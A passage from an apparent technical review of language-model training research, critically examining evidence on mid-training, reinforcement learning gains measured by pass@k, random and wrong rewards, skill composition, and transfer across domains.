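Jaccard similarity is the number of distinct tokens that occur in both datasets divided by the number that occur in either. Cosine similarity compares the two lists of token frequencies and is highest when they are proportional. JS similarity treats the frequencies as probability distributions and compares them using the Jensen–Shannon divergence. The "proximity advantage" of a mixture is its proximity to the fine-tuning data minus C4's proximity to that data. Proximity is measured on the whole mixture, so in a mixture of 20% code and 80% C4, the C4 dilutes the code and lowers the score.

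Across pairs of mixture and task, proximity advantage correlated with improvement at 0.869 for the smallest models, and less strongly for larger ones. The correlation for the smallest models is strong, but the measure ignores word order, so a correct proof and the same proof with its tokens shuffled would get the same score. The correlation therefore doesn't show whether the models reasoned better or became more familiar with a field's vocabulary and notation.

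Liu and colleagues describe mid-training as a bridge and give a mathematical argument for it. They show that the rise in pretraining loss during fine-tuning is at most

−η · Σ⟨∇J_P, ∇J_T⟩ + L_P · η · (J_T(θ₀) − J_T*)

J_P and J_T are the losses on the pretraining and fine-tuning data, η is the step size, and L_P limits how sharply the slope of J_P can change. The first term grows when the two datasets pull the weights in opposite directions. The second grows with the gap between the fine-tuning loss at the start, J_T(θ₀), and its lowest possible value, J_T*. Mid-training on related data lowers the starting loss and so shrinks the second term. The formula gives only an upper limit on forgetting under simplifying assumptions, so lowering that limit doesn't guarantee less forgetting.

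The benefit was uneven. Code mid-training lowered the C4 loss after fine-tuning on Python by 0.42 relative to the baseline for the 410-million-parameter model, but by only 0.005 for the 1-billion-parameter model. After fine-tuning on the other three tasks, the larger model had a slightly higher C4 loss with code mid-training than the baseline did.

Timing also mattered. When code made up 80% of the mixture, models did best if it was introduced early, but if it was introduced after 105 billion tokens they did much worse than with a 10% share. A larger share didn't make up for a later start. Results worsened from a 10% share at 42 billion tokens to 20% at 63 billion and 30% at 84 billion, even though the later schedules included more code in total (about 13 billion tokens against 9 billion). The paper suggests that models lose plasticity, the capacity to adapt, as pretraining goes on. Part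 of this may come from the learning rate, which controls the size of each weight update and had fallen to about a tenth of its peak by 105 billion tokens. A low learning rate explains why late data has less effect, but not why a large late share does worse than a small one.

Timing also complicates their conclusion that mid-training should retain some general text. They compared a mixture containing 20% code, used from 12.6 billion tokens onwards, with a complete switch to code at 83 billion. The mixture performed better, but its much earlier start may explain some of the difference.

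### Seven models with the same mid-training

*PRISM* (Runwal, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) tested mid-training on seven released base models of 3 to 24 billion parameters. Each received about 27 billion tokens of mathematics, code, science, conversations and general web text. The table shows average scores before and after mid-training. The science test is GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions, and the general score averages six older benchmarks.

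| Model | Mathematics | Code | Science | General |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite-3.3 (8B) | 9.0 → 48.8 | 2.1 → 10.6 | 22.6 → 29.1 | 66.2 → 66.5 |
| Granite-4 Micro (3B) | 26.3 → 43.0 | 1.3 → 8.6 | 21.6 → 34.3 | 66.0 → 62.9 |
| Granite-4-H Micro (3B) | 13.3 → 46.6 | 0.7 → 11.8 | 20.9 → 32.7 | 64.5 → 64.2 |
| Nemotron-H (8B) | 18.0 → 39.5 | 2.4 → 11.8 | 4.2 → 32.0 | 71.4 → 68.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.6 → 41.3 | 0.1 → 9.8 | 26.9 → 24.1 | 60.9 → 60.0 |
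| Llama-3.1 (8B) | 2.2 → 36.4 | 0.0 → 5.8 | 20.2 → 21.0 | 62.8 → 65.2 |
| Mistral-Small (24B) | 9.5 → 47.0 | 0.2 → 10.1 | 22.6 → 22.1 | 75.0 → 69.5 |

The mathematics gains are very large for so little training, but the starting scores understate what the base models could do. Llama-3.1 scored 6.5% on MATH-500 here and 20.8% in *OctoThinker*, which showed it four worked examples first. Base models also gave short answers. On a sample of MATH-500 problems, Granite-3.3's median answer grew from 120 tokens to 2,254 after mid-training, and its success rate rose from 16.9% to 75.5%. Much of the gain may come from learning to write long solutions, which could use mathematics the model already knew.

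Varying the mixture at a fixed budget gives better evidence about transfer. Mid-training Granite-3.3 without code or science data raised its mathematics average to 36.4, left code almost unchanged at 2.8 and lowered science to 17.3. Adding code data raised code to 10.7 and mathematics to 45.0. Adding science data as well raised science to 29.1 and mathematics to 48.8. Mathematics improved even though the other subjects took up part of the budget. This looks like transfer between subjects, although the added data also contained long worked solutions, and the models may have learned a general habit from them. Llama-3.1's mathematics average, however, fell slightly when science data was added.

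#### What the models lost

Runwal and colleagues say that their mid-training preserves general performance. Granite-3.3's average supports this only because it includes GSM8K, where the model's score rose by 18 points. Its average on the other five tests fell from 68.1 to 64.9. Its score on HellaSwag, a test of everyday situations, fell by about 5 points, and Mistral-Small's full general average fell by a similar amount.

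Performance on long documents fell much further. Mid-training used texts of at most 8,000 tokens, and after training on the mathematics and code mixture, Granite-3.3's score on retrieving information from 128,000-token inputs dropped from 59.1 to 6.5. The researchers then averaged the weights of the base model (15%) and the mid-trained model (85%) and briefly trained the result on long texts, which raised the score to 42.2.

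In the study, a 3-billion-parameter Granite model scored 77.4% on MATH-500 when mid-training came after all of its pretraining, and 61.7% to 65.9% when it came sooner. The later starting points had received more pretraining, whereas Liu and colleagues kept the total amount of training constant, so this result does not necessarily contradict their finding that earlier is better.

#### What reinforcement learning added

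Reinforcement learning after mid-training produced further, smaller gains. The average score over mathematics, code and science rose from 7.5 to 21.1 with mid-training and then to 29.7 with reinforcement learning for Llama-3.1, from 9.2 to 25.1 and then 35.1 for Mistral-7B, and from 11.2 to 29.5 and then 41.8 for Granite-3.3. Without mid-training, reinforcement learning achieved much less, and AIME scores stayed near zero for every model tested except Nemotron-H.

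That last comparison is biased against the base models. For the main runs, Runwal and colleagues chose mathematics problems that the mid-trained Granite-3.3 solved exactly once in 16 attempts. These problems are at the edge of that model's competence and probably beyond the base model's. The models without mid-training also received 27 billion fewer tokens. Mid-training clearly helps, but the base models might have learned more from easier problems.

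The most informative part of the study varies science data separately in mid-training and in reinforcement learning. All of these models also trained on mathematics and code in both stages. The scores are for GPQA-Diamond.

| Science in mid-training | Science in reinforcement learning | Llama-3.1 | Granite-3.3 | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 23.1 | 35.5 | 29.1 |
| No | Yes | 24.8 | 35.7 | 28.3 |
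| Yes | No | 34.0 | 52.9 | 40.9 |
| Yes | Yes | 36.0 | 51.5 | 41.8 |

Adding science data to mid-training raised final scores by 11 to 17 points, while adding it to reinforcement learning made almost no difference. The paper's headline figure of 17 to 28 points is the gain during reinforcement learning. Granite-3.3 with science in its mid-training rose from 29.1 to 52.9 after reinforcement learning on only mathematics and code. This practice seems to have made the science learned earlier more usable, a combination of forward and sideways transfer that could not have been predicted from either stage's scores alone.

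GPQA-Diamond questions have four options, so guessing gives 25%, yet several models scored below 20% after mid-training. They were probably failing to finish their answers or give them in a readable form. Part of the later improvement could therefore come from learning to finish and format answers, though this can't easily explain the gap between models with and without science data once both had gone through reinforcement learning.

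Runwal and colleagues also tracked coding problems that Granite-3.3 had failed in all 16 attempts, and found that it gradually learned to solve some of them. They call these problems initially unsolvable, but a model that solves a problem 5% of the time has a 44% chance of failing it 16 times in a row. Granite-3.3 was also training on these problems.

#### Internal representations before and after

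To see how each stage changed the models internally, the researchers used linear centred kernel alignment (CKA). They fed the same 200 texts to two versions of a model. A layer of the network turns each token into a long list of numbers, and averaging over the tokens gives one list per text. Let X and Y be the resulting tables for the two versions, with one row per text and the mean of each column subtracted. Then

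CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. CKA is high when texts that lie close together in one version also lie close together in the other. As an invented example, suppose each version describes three texts by a single number. If X is (−1, 0, 1) and Y is (−2, 0, 2), then YᵀX is 4 and CKA is 16/(2 × 8) = 1, because the texts have the same relative positions. If Y is (1, −2, 1), YᵀX is 0 and so is CKA.

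CKA between the mid-trained model and the same model after reinforcement learning stayed above 0.998 at every layer, for three models and three kinds of text. Mid-training changed the models' representations much more. On GSM8K problems, CKA between the base and mid-trained versions fell to about 0.63 at Granite-3.3's last layer and 0.41 at one of Nemotron-H's later layers.

The weights changed in a similar way. Mid-training changed over 90% of Granite-3.3's weights by at least 1%. Reinforcement learning changed about 4% of them by that much and moved the weights 580 times less overall. Runwal and colleagues conclude that mid-training restructures a model, which reinforcement learning then refines.

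This fits the benchmark results, but the training settings account for some of the contrast. Mid-training took 25,000 steps at a peak learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵, while reinforcement learning took 1,000 steps at a hundredth of that rate, with a penalty for drifting, so it could hardly have moved the weights as far. Ability can also change while similarity stays high. Llama-3.1's success rate on the sampled MATH-500 problems rose from 43.1% to 64.6% during reinforcement learning while its CKA stayed above 0.999. An average over all the tokens in a fixed text may barely reflect a change at the few points that determine whether a solution is correct.

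### General gains or familiar problems

Better scores after mid-training could mean that a model reasons better in general, or that its new data resembled the test. *OctoThinker* provides direct evidence for the second explanation. In its trials, solved problems derived from benchmark collections such as GSM8K and MATH led to better results after reinforcement learning than question-and-answer data taken from ordinary web documents. *OctoThinker* then selected its final data partly because they resembled competition problems. The domain-specific gains in the bridging study also support this explanation.

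Runwal and colleagues also tested their models on the 2026 AIME competition, which appeared after training had finished, so the models can't have memorised its questions. During reinforcement learning, Granite-3.3's score on it rose from about 33% to 37%, and Mistral-Small's from about 30% to 38%. But the models had been trained on a great many competition problems, so the result shows generalisation to new problems of a familiar type.

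None of these designs can show that mid-training raised a general ability. To show that, researchers would need tests unlike the added data and a control model trained on equally long worked solutions about something else. Granite-3.3's mid-training without code or science data comes closest to this design, and there code scores hardly changed and science scores fell.

### When more pretraining hurts

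So far, more early training has usually helped when the data suited the task. Springer, Goyal and colleagues reported an exception in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025). They compared versions of OLMo-1B, an open 1-billion-parameter model, from different points in its pretraining. After instruction tuning, the version pretrained on 3 trillion tokens scored over 2% worse on several standard benchmarks than the version pretrained on 2.3 trillion.

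Their explanation is that long pretraining makes a model more sensitive to any change in its weights. Even random noise of a fixed size does more damage after more pretraining. One way to picture this is that, near its minimum, the loss on earlier material rises by roughly ½ · δᵀHδ when fine-tuning moves the weights by δ, where H describes how steeply the loss curves. If H grows during pretraining, the same fine-tuning step raises that loss more. The base model keeps improving with more pretraining, but past some point the extra damage from fine-tuning outweighs the improvement.

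*EvoLM* (2025), by Qi, Nie and colleagues, gives a milder version of this warning. They trained more than 100 models of 1 and 4 billion parameters through pretraining, continued pretraining on a specialised domain, SFT and reinforcement learning. Excessive pretraining or post-training brought diminishing returns. Continued pretraining helped connect the general and specialised stages, but needed measures against forgetting.

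Despite the evidence of overtraining, more training on relevant data needn't make a model harder to improve. Raising Llama's mid-training from 20 to 100 billion tokens improved the outcome of reinforcement learning. The chess researchers' language model also gained more from reinforcement learning after more pretraining, but its pretraining stopped at 200 billion tokens, far below the range in which OLMo-1B deteriorated. Liu and colleagues suggest that mid-training might prevent overtraining by introducing specialised data earlier, but they did not test this.

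The effect of larger fine-tuning steps is also hard to separate from the effect of the model's fragility. Liu and colleagues pretrained all their models on 128 billion tokens, which is about 1,800 tokens per parameter for the smallest and 128 for the largest. After fine-tuning on Python, the smallest model had a C4 loss of 6.15 and the largest 3.08. Heavier pretraining relative to size could have made the smallest model more fragile, but small models have higher losses anyway, and the smallest model's best learning rate for the Python task was about 11 times higher than the largest model's.

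## Comparing models before and after reinforcement learning

Comparing the problems a model can solve before and after reinforcement learning shows more directly what the training contributes. Researchers disagree about whether the results show that reinforcement learning gives models new abilities or mostly makes them reliable at things they could already do occasionally. Pass@k is the usual measure in this dispute.

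### Where the base model overtakes the trained one

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gave the dispute its present form. Its main base models were Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5 with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and it compared each with a version that other researchers had trained by RLVR on GSM8K and MATH problems. The models were allowed 128 attempts per problem on most of the six mathematics benchmarks and 1,024 on the small competition sets, AIME and AMC.

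The models trained with reinforcement learning did better than the base models on a single attempt. With more attempts, the base models caught up, and they overtook the reinforcement-learned models somewhere in the tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of quantitative science and mathematics questions, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at 128 attempts. Coding and visual reasoning models showed the same pattern.

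To see how curves can cross like this, suppose the base model solves each of two problems on 2% of attempts, and training raises its success rate to 90% on the first but lowers it to zero on the second. Average pass@1 rises from 2% to 45%. Pass@128 falls from about 92% to 50%, because within 128 attempts the trained model almost always solves the first problem and never solves the second. The curves cross at k = 35, where the base model's chance of at least one success first exceeds 50%. Training can therefore make a model far more useful while shrinking the set of problems it can ever solve.

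On AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, and the trained model solved 19, all of them among the 23. Yue and colleagues also found that the base model gave fairly high probability to the trained model's solutions, though they checked this on only two problems. They conclude that the base model sets the limit on what current RLVR can achieve. By contrast, a model fine-tuned on solutions from a stronger model beat its base model at every k, so the limit doesn't apply to all post-training.

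The results were milder in their own, more controlled runs. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 2,000 competition-level problems from Omni-MATH and tested it on other Omni-MATH problems and on MATH-500.

| Training steps | Omni-MATH pass@1 | Omni-MATH pass@256 | MATH-500 pass@1 | MATH-500 pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
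| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

After 150 steps, pass@1 had more than doubled on both tests, while pass@256 had barely changed. The paper also tested five other reinforcement learning algorithms. The resulting models all scored slightly above the base model at k = 256 on MATH-500, and three did so on Omni-MATH. These differences are too small to show that reinforcement learning expanded coverage, but they also don't fit the claim that base models consistently score higher at large k. The loss of coverage became clear only with further training, which added little to pass@1.

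A loss of variety in the model's answers probably explains part of the decline, and *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026) lists several papers that link the two. When Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's sampling temperature until its outputs were as varied as the base model's, the gap narrowed but didn't close. Making more attempts at each problem during training also helped. A KL penalty made pass@128 much worse, which is odd because a stronger penalty had protected pass@64 in the *Echo Chamber* experiments.

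### Questions gained and questions lost

In *ProRL* (2025), Liu, Diao and colleagues argued the opposite. They thought the crossing was limited to fields such as mathematics, where base models had already received a lot of training, and that reinforcement learning could expand what models can do in other fields. They gave a 1.5-billion-parameter model an unusually long run of reinforcement learning, with several measures to stop its answers from becoming uniform. One was to periodically reset the reference model in the KL penalty, which lets the trained model drift further from where it started.

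In *The Invisible Leash?*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) then tested the ProRL models with many more attempts per question. Four of *ProRL*'s eight authors also worked on this second paper, so it is unlikely to be biased against the first. A model solved a question if it produced at least one correct answer in up to 8,192 attempts for mathematics, or up to 2,048 for most other subjects. The table counts the questions solved by both models, by only one, and by neither.

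| Trained model | Both | Only after training | Only before training | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL, version 1 (1.5B) | 2,400 | 36 | 163 | 805 |
| ProRL, version 2 (1.5B) | 2,388 | 48 | 175 | 793 |
| AceReason-Nemotron (7B) | 2,715 | 28 | 56 | 605 |
| Skywork-OR1 (7B) | 2,685 | 26 | 86 | 607 |
| AceReason-Nemotron (14B) | 2,418 | 8 | 23 | 501 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus (14B) | 2,474 | 16 | 23 | 437 |

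Every model lost more questions than it gained. Some of these changes are due to chance, since a question that a model solves about once in 8,000 attempts can be solved in one batch and not in the next. But chance would produce about as many gains as losses, so it can't easily account for 163 losses against 36 gains. For the 14-billion-parameter models, the difference between 23 losses and 16 gains could well be noise.

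The averages hide large differences between tasks. On a hard graph-colouring task, ProRL training raised pass@1 from 12% to 96%, but the base model also solved every problem when given 2,048 attempts, as the ProRL model did. The training therefore brought a large practical improvement with no change in coverage. On counting animals' legs, it raised accuracy on one attempt from 4% to 28%, but with 1,024 attempts the ProRL model reached only 30% and the base model reached 40%. On three other tasks, including a puzzle about transforming rows of digits, the ProRL model still scored higher at the largest number of attempts tested. *ProRL*'s claim therefore holds for some tasks, although the new questions made up only 1.5% to 2% of those its models solved.

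The remaining gains may also be partly due to better answer formatting. ProRL's training included the puzzle collection that these tasks come from, and the base model often gave answers in a format that the checking program rejected. Wu and colleagues rewrote the prompts and the checker so that more formats would pass, such as a palindrome with spaces between its letters. *ProRL* used a different procedure, so its original scores aren't directly comparable with theirs.

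The "base models" used by ProRL, AceReason and Skywork had already been trained, after pretraining, to imitate the long solutions of DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger reasoning model. Reinforcement learning might have produced more gains in a less prepared model. In Wu and colleagues' results for OLMo-2 (1 billion parameters), gains were much more common, at 83 questions, but losses still outnumbered them, at 104.

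Training on mathematics doesn't inevitably reduce coverage. Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same problems with either SFT or DAPO, a variant of GRPO. On Minerva, the DAPO model solved more problems with one attempt (40.8% versus 36.0%), but the SFT model solved more with 256 attempts (66.9% versus 55.2%). The SFT model learned from worked solutions, which gave it information that the DAPO model had to find on its own.

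### Random and wrong rewards

If reinforcement learning mostly draws out what a model can already do, the reward might not need to be very accurate. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Spurious Rewards* by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and replacing the correct reward with progressively worse ones. Before this training, the model's accuracy on MATH-500 was 49.4%.

| What earned the reward | Gain in points |
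|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer in a box | 13.8 |

A coin toss carries no information about mathematics, so the 21.4-point gain must have come from something already in the model. Much of it came from a habit of writing Python code. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote code in 65% of its answers, although it could not run the code and had to predict the output. Answers with code were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for answers without it. Training with any of the poor rewards raised the share of answers with code to about 90% or higher. Making the model begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its accuracy by 15 points without any further training.

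The same rewards mostly failed with Llama and OLMo models, which either wrote no code or wrote it badly. Making Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct begin its answers with the same sentence about Python lowered its accuracy from 36.8% to 15.2%. The models that wrote no code had no coding habit for reinforcement learning to amplify, and their way of reasoning hardly changed.

Random rewards can push a model in a consistent direction, even though GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, which should make random encouragement and discouragement cancel out. Shao and colleagues, in the 2026 revision of their paper, attribute the drift to clipping, a rule that limits how much one update can change a token's probability. If the limit is a 20% increase, a token with a probability of 10% can rise only to 12% before the rule stops rewarding the increase. A token at 90% has a limit of 108%, which it can never reach.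 The rule therefore holds back rare choices more than common ones. When the researchers turned clipping off, the steady rise disappeared and the outcome varied randomly between runs.

Test contamination is another possible explanation. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of noisy rewards, reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct 54.6% of MATH-500 problems from 60% of their text, while Llama-3.1-8B could reconstruct 3.8%. A model that has seen the problems may also have seen the answers, and random rewards could be helping it recall them. On AIME 2024, random and wrong rewards each raised scores by about 10 points. On AIME 2025, whose questions the models can't have seen, all rewards except the correct one changed scores by between −0.4 and 4.5 points. The review also reports that only correct rewards gave stable gains on a clean benchmark. It cites a third group of researchers,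 who think the clipping effect is too small to matter and found gains in some models outside the Qwen family.

The score before training can also be an unreliable baseline because it depends on the prompt. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) notes that Qwen-Math models are very sensitive to the prompt, and that leaving out the usual instruction to box the answer can shift the baseline substantially. Shao and colleagues found that even meaningless placeholder text in the prompt could raise it. Some of the apparent gain from training with a random reward may therefore only make up for a bad prompt.

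Contamination can also distort the pass@k comparisons. If a base model has memorised some solutions, it will eventually produce them given enough attempts, and will appear to reason better than it does. This can't fully explain why base models overtake their RL-trained versions at large k, because Yue and colleagues also saw this with Llama.

Correct rewards still have effects that random ones do not. With correct rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-7B first used more code and then gradually less, as its reasoning in ordinary language improved. When Shao and colleagues withheld the reward from any answer containing Python, correct rewards still improved the model, but rewards for boxing the answer no longer did. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) separates the effects of correct and random rewards by applying both to checkpoints from one pretraining run. Early checkpoints barely improved with either.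 Later ones improved with correct rewards but hardly with random ones, and some random-reward runs reached high accuracy only with checkpoints from mid-training. A model seems to pass through a period in which it has the necessary knowledge but can use it well only after accurate feedback, so "already present" does not describe the resulting ability well.

### New combinations of known skills

An ability might also be new because it combines old ones. A hypothetical model might be able to reverse a word and to delete every second letter, but fail to apply one operation to the result of the other. Yuan, Chen and colleagues studied this kind of combination in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (2025). *Select and Improve* (2026) summarises their result as showing that reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine basic skills it already has.

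*Select and Improve* reports a result that is hard to reconcile with this. Its problems are chains of small calculations in a form of clock arithmetic, each using the previous answer. Reinforcement learning made the model much better at chains of three to five calculations if SFT had included chains of two. When SFT had included only single calculations, the model did not improve with reinforcement learning on the same long chains, even though it could do every step.

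The two findings may be compatible if Yuan and colleagues' model could already complete a chain occasionally. Such problems would then be at the edge of its competence, as in the word-problem experiments. Neither paper shows whether this explains why their findings differ.

The effect of reinforcement learning also depends on what the model practises. *OMEGA* (2025) used reinforcement learning to train models on pairs of mathematical skills separately, and accuracy on the individual skills often exceeded 69%. The models then mostly failed on problems that needed both skills at once, and their accuracy on problems that called for a different strategy stayed near zero. In *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026), training on combined tasks improved the individual skills as well, but training on individual skills was not always enough for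 the combined tasks.

*Composition-RL* (2026) has the best evidence from larger models. It links pairs of existing problems so that the answer to the first supplies a number in the second. Models trained on these pairs did much better than models trained on single problems when tested on chains of three, which they had not been trained on. Accuracy was 69.4% against 40.3% at 4 billion parameters, and 78.4% against 58.5% at 30 billion. Training on pairs did generalise to longer chains, but the paper compares two ways of doing reinforcement learning, and average accuracy can't show whether the original model would have solved the same chains in a thousand attempts.

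In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) examined the structure of models' solutions, which pass@k scores don't measure. They used Countdown, a game in which a player combines given numbers to reach a target. With 2, 3, 4 and 5, a player can reach 26 with the balanced expression (2 × 3) + (4 × 5), which has two independent parts, or 25 with the nested expression 5 + (4 × (3 + 2)). After reinforcement learning, models solved problems with more numbers than they had trained on and used arrangements that were not in their training. They learned balanced arrangements before deeply nested ones and remained weak on expressions with most of the operations on the right-hand side, as in the second example.

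### The limits of pass@k as evidence

At the values of k in these studies, guessing is a serious problem because every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. A program that picked numbers at random would hit the right one within 1,024 attempts 64% of the time, and within 8,192 attempts 99.97% of the time. In Wu and colleagues' tests on AIME 2024, the base model scored 93.3% with 8,192 attempts and ProRL scored 83.3%, both worse than random guessing would have done. Language models don't guess uniformly, but a model whose wrong answers are more scattered is more likely to hit the right one by chance, which could explain some of the base model's lead.

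Guessing doesn't explain every case in which the base model overtakes the trained one as the number of attempts grows. Yue and colleagues removed the AIME problems that the base model could sometimes answer without any working, and the pattern persisted on the remaining 18. Programs are also very hard to get right by luck, because they have to pass a series of tests. On one set of 323 coding problems, Wu and colleagues found that ProRL failed to solve 21 that the base model had solved, and solved 10 that the base model hadn't.

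A model can also reach a correct answer through faulty reasoning. Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest GSM8K problems that each model had solved. The base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On the hardest AIME problems, the base model had one for 5 of 6, after they set aside one unclear case, and the trained model for 4 of 6. These results suggest that both models could solve nearly all of these GSM8K problems with sound reasoning, but the AIME sample is too small to support much of a conclusion.

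Judging whether a solution is sound can also be difficult. The paper prints as correct the base model's solution to an AIME problem about how many residents of a town own four kinds of object. The model adds up the ownership figures and gets 1,924 instead of 2,024, then subtracts 805 instead of 905. The two errors cancel out, so the final answer of 73 is right. A lenient reader might accept the solution because its method is sound, but a strict one would not count it as a success.

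Stricter scoring could change the comparison. Wu and colleagues report that Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) count an attempt as correct only if both its reasoning and its answer are correct, and that reinforcement learning looks better on this measure than on ordinary pass@k. Yet *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) found that on some tasks, the written reasoning of a model rewarded for its answers had little influence on those answers. Training without any written reasoning brought similar gains on those tasks.

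Failing in all k attempts doesn't prove that a base model can't produce a solution, whatever the value of k, because a language model gives every possible text at least a tiny probability. Zero successes in 256 attempts are compatible with a success rate of up to about 1.2%, and zero in 8,192 with a rate of up to about 0.04% (at 95% confidence). The sampling settings can also hide solutions. Both Yue and colleagues and Wu and colleagues discarded the least likely tokens at each step, keeping only the most likely ones that together made up 95% of the probability. If training raises one token's probability from 80% to 96%, these settings remove every alternative, and the count misses any solution that needs one of them, even though the trained model still gives that solution some probability.

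*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) proposes a workable standard by which a model has gained capacity if it solves problems that the base model could not solve with the same large number of attempts. Whether an ability counts as new then depends on how many attempts are allowed. If a base model solves a problem once in a million attempts, it will almost certainly fail in 8,192 attempts. Training that raises the success rate to 50% creates a new ability for practical purposes, even though the base model could already produce the solution on rare occasions. The crossing results show that the runs examined so far rarely created abilities in this way in mathematics. These results come from models of at most 32 billion parameters, and Yue and colleagues leave open whether much more reinforcement learning would eventually put the trained model ahead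 at every k. Pass@k on mathematics problems also can't show whether the gains in pass@1 extend to other subjects.

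## Training in one domain and testing in others

Two studies directly test whether training a model in one domain, such as mathematics, also improves it in others, such as coding, law or medicine. Their conclusions seem to conflict. *Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu et al., 2025) reports that gains from reinforcement learning can vanish on tasks that need a different kind of reasoning. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li et al., 2026) finds that reinforcement learning on mathematics alone transfers fairly well, while the usual form of SFT often damages other abilities.

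### Eighteen released models

Hu and colleagues first audited 18 models that other developers had trained with reinforcement learning and released with details of their training data. The models had 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, and each was compared with its base model on 16 benchmarks. Four of these test mathematics and seven test coding. The other five, which the paper calls "knowledge-intensive", cover medicine, law, finance and checking claims against tables.

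The averages weight each test by its number of questions. For example, a gain of 2 points on 1,000 questions and a loss of 10 points on 100 questions would average to a gain of 0.9 points. On average, the models gained 2.87 points on in-domain tests and lost 3.19 on out-of-domain tests. The table shows the median and some individual models, including the most extreme.

| Model | Domain of training | In-domain change | Out-of-domain change |
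|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR (1.5B) | Mathematics | +5.40 | +1.67 |
| Skywork-o1-Open (8B) | Code, mathematics | +6.96 | −26.41 |
| Absolute Zero Reasoner-Coder (7B) | Code | +30.12 | −23.31 |
| Absolute Zero Reasoner-Coder (14B) | Code | +25.01 | +24.34 |
| Fino1 (8B) | Finance | −3.84 | −27.89 |
| Thespis (8B) | Chat | −26.01 | −4.73 |
| Nemotron-Nano (8B) | Instruction following | +7.07 | +13.22 |
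| Median of all 18 | | +1.7 | −2.5 |

Thirteen of the 18 models did better in-domain than out-of-domain, but Skywork-o1, Fino1 and the smaller Absolute Zero model in the table account for the whole average gap of 6 points. The gap among the other fifteen averages about zero, or 1.4 points without Thespis, the only model that did much better out-of-domain. The paper also gives two different figures for the 7-billion-parameter Absolute Zero model's out-of-domain change, −23.31 and −38.80.

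Some of the extreme results probably reflect answer formats more than reasoning. Fino1's base model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, scored 3.26% on PubMedQA, a medical test whose answers are yes, no or maybe. Guessing would score about 33%, so the model must usually have failed to give an answer the scoring program could read. Fino1 itself scored 1.28%, but a drop between two such scores provides almost no evidence about medical reasoning.

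The Absolute Zero models raise a similar doubt. Hu and colleagues report that training multiplied the 7-billion-parameter model's odds of success on coding tests (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by about 22. If all the coding questions formed a single test, a 30-point gain with that odds ratio would mean a rise from about 2% to 32%. The base model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, specialises in code and is unlikely to have scored that low. The 14-billion-parameter version improved by about 25 points both in-domain and out-of-domain, as it might if training had mainly taught it to give usable answers.

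A single model with such a doubtful starting score can't support Hu and colleagues' conclusion that the reinforcement learning algorithm, rather than overfitting to a large training set, causes the poor transfer. They base this conclusion on the 7-billion-parameter Absolute Zero model, which transferred poorly even though it practised on tasks it generated itself.

In the audit, models trained only on mathematics gained an average of 2.18 points in mathematics and 4.77 in code. Those trained only on code gained an average of 9.49 points in code and 15.44 in mathematics, but three of these five models are from Absolute Zero. Training on mathematics, code or both left scores on the knowledge tests almost unchanged, with an average loss of 0.27 points.

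### Separate training on mathematics, code and knowledge

Released models differ in their data, algorithms and starting points, so Hu and colleagues also ran an experiment in which only the training data varied. They started with three copies of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model already trained to imitate the long solutions of DeepSeek-R1. They trained each copy with GRPO on 40,000 problems from a single domain, using the same settings and one pass through the data. For the knowledge domain, they drew problems from a collection covering many subjects, after removing mathematics, code and questions of pure recall.

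| Training domain | Mathematics tests | Code tests | Knowledge tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +3.13 | Gain | Clear loss |
| Code | −0.15 | Gain | Significant loss |
| Knowledge | Significant gain | −0.02 | Significant loss |

The paper describes most of these results in words and charts. The two figures near zero follow from its list of the lowest result among the three models on each group of tests.

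Transfer was uneven even between mathematics and code, the two most similar domains. Training on mathematics improved performance on code, but training on code did not improve performance on mathematics. The model trained on knowledge questions improved in mathematics but got worse on the knowledge tests, even though its average reward rose by 71% during training. This decline may be partly because "knowledge" covers several domains, so a model can get better at the training questions without learning anything it needs for legal or medical ones.

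Hu and colleagues explain the pattern by the kinds of steps that tasks require. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 solve 1,470 benchmark problems and used GPT-4o to label each step of its reasoning as planning, setting up, executing, checking and so on. They then compared the mix of steps in two domains using the Jeffreys divergence,

J = Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ) · ln(pᵢ / qᵢ)

where pᵢ and qᵢ are the shares of step type i in the two domains. Suppose planning and executing each make up half the steps in one domain, while the other has a quarter planning and three quarters executing. J is then 0.25 × ln 2 + 0.25 × ln 1.5, or about 0.27. The measured values were 0.18 between mathematics and code, 0.29 between mathematics and knowledge, and 0.69 between code and knowledge.

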